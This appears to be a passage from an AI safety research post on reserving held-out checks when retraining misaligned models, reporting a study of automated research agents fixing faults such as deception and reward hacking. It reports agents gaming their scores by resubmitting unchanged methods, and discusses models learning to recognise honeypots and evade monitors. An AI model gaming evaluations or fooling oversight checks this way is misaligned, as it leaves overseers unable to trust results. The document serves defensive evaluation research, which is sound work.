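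*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some of the available signals and keeping the rest for evaluation. This works only if the two groups have different blind spots. If a developer trains on one set of honeypots and tests on another, a model that has learned to recognise honeypots may pass both.

### Automated researchers and held-out checks

AI systems can now do much of this retraining themselves, which raises the number of rounds from a handful to hundreds. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training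 methods, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and sharing their scores.

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per fault. Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as 0.5. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

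For the small models, Chen and colleagues did judge success with held-out checks. Each fault had one extra benchmark that the agents never saw, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top method on the agents' leaderboard scored better on this benchmark than the untrained model. When agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

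The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a fully independent test of those they chose. They recognised this and used Petri, the automated behavioural tester, as the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Without held-out checks, the agents' own scores would have exaggerated their success. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas scored lower but who could not revise them.

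Some agents also exploited the noise on purpose. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. None of the flagged methods were among the reported results.

In one experiment with weaker safeguards of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was not held out, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score. The result shows that an AI can quickly improve a frontier model's score on a known audit, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model would pass a different one.

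All of these checks were behavioural and covered faults that people already knew how to measure. Anthropic cautions that tests like Petri are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study is good evidence that automated retraining can reduce known, visible faults, but little evidence about scheming, which might not show up on any of the benchmarks.

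### Reserving checks and recording attempts

Developers should decide before training which checks will guide it and which they will reserve for the end. At least one reserved check should use a kind of evidence that the training checks do not. If training uses behavioural scores and written reasoning, that reserved check should examine activations.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put training pressure on something they meant to hold out, and then badly misjudge the model's risk. For example, training data that superficially resembles a honeypot may make a model better at recognising honeypots. Isolating the held-out data with the operating system, as Chen and colleagues do, is safer than relying on people or agents not to look at it. Developers should also search the training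 data for material that resembles the reserved tests.

A reserved check loses some of its independence once its result influences the next round of training, even if nobody trains on it directly. If a model fails a reserved check and the developer uses the details to repair it, the developer should move that check to the training group and use a fresh one for the final decision. Developers therefore need more reserved checks than they expect to use, and should look at only some of them after each round.

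Developers also need to confirm that a reserved check still works on the retrained model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to the original model to distinguish problems the model could solve from problems without a derivable answer, and never trained against the probe. In ten training runs that collapsed, the probe still ranked the two kinds of problem well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But its scores had shifted so far that the average unsolvable problem now fell on the "solvable" side of the original cutoff. Anyone who kept that cutoff would have missed most of what the probe could still detect. Planting a known defect in a copy of the retrained model and measuring the check's hit rate again would reveal this sort of failure.

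The record should include every attempt, not just the one that passed. For each attempt, it should state what the developer changed and why, which checks influenced the change, and the result of each check. It should also count repeated runs of the same check. A misaligned model with a 40% chance of passing each run of a noisy check has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three independent runs.

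Finally, the developer should decide how many attempts to allow before seeing the first result. In the example with two possible families of methods, a developer who requires 60% confidence could accept a pass on the first or second attempt but not on the third. After two failures, they would need a new diagnosis, a different method or a new check before another pass could count.
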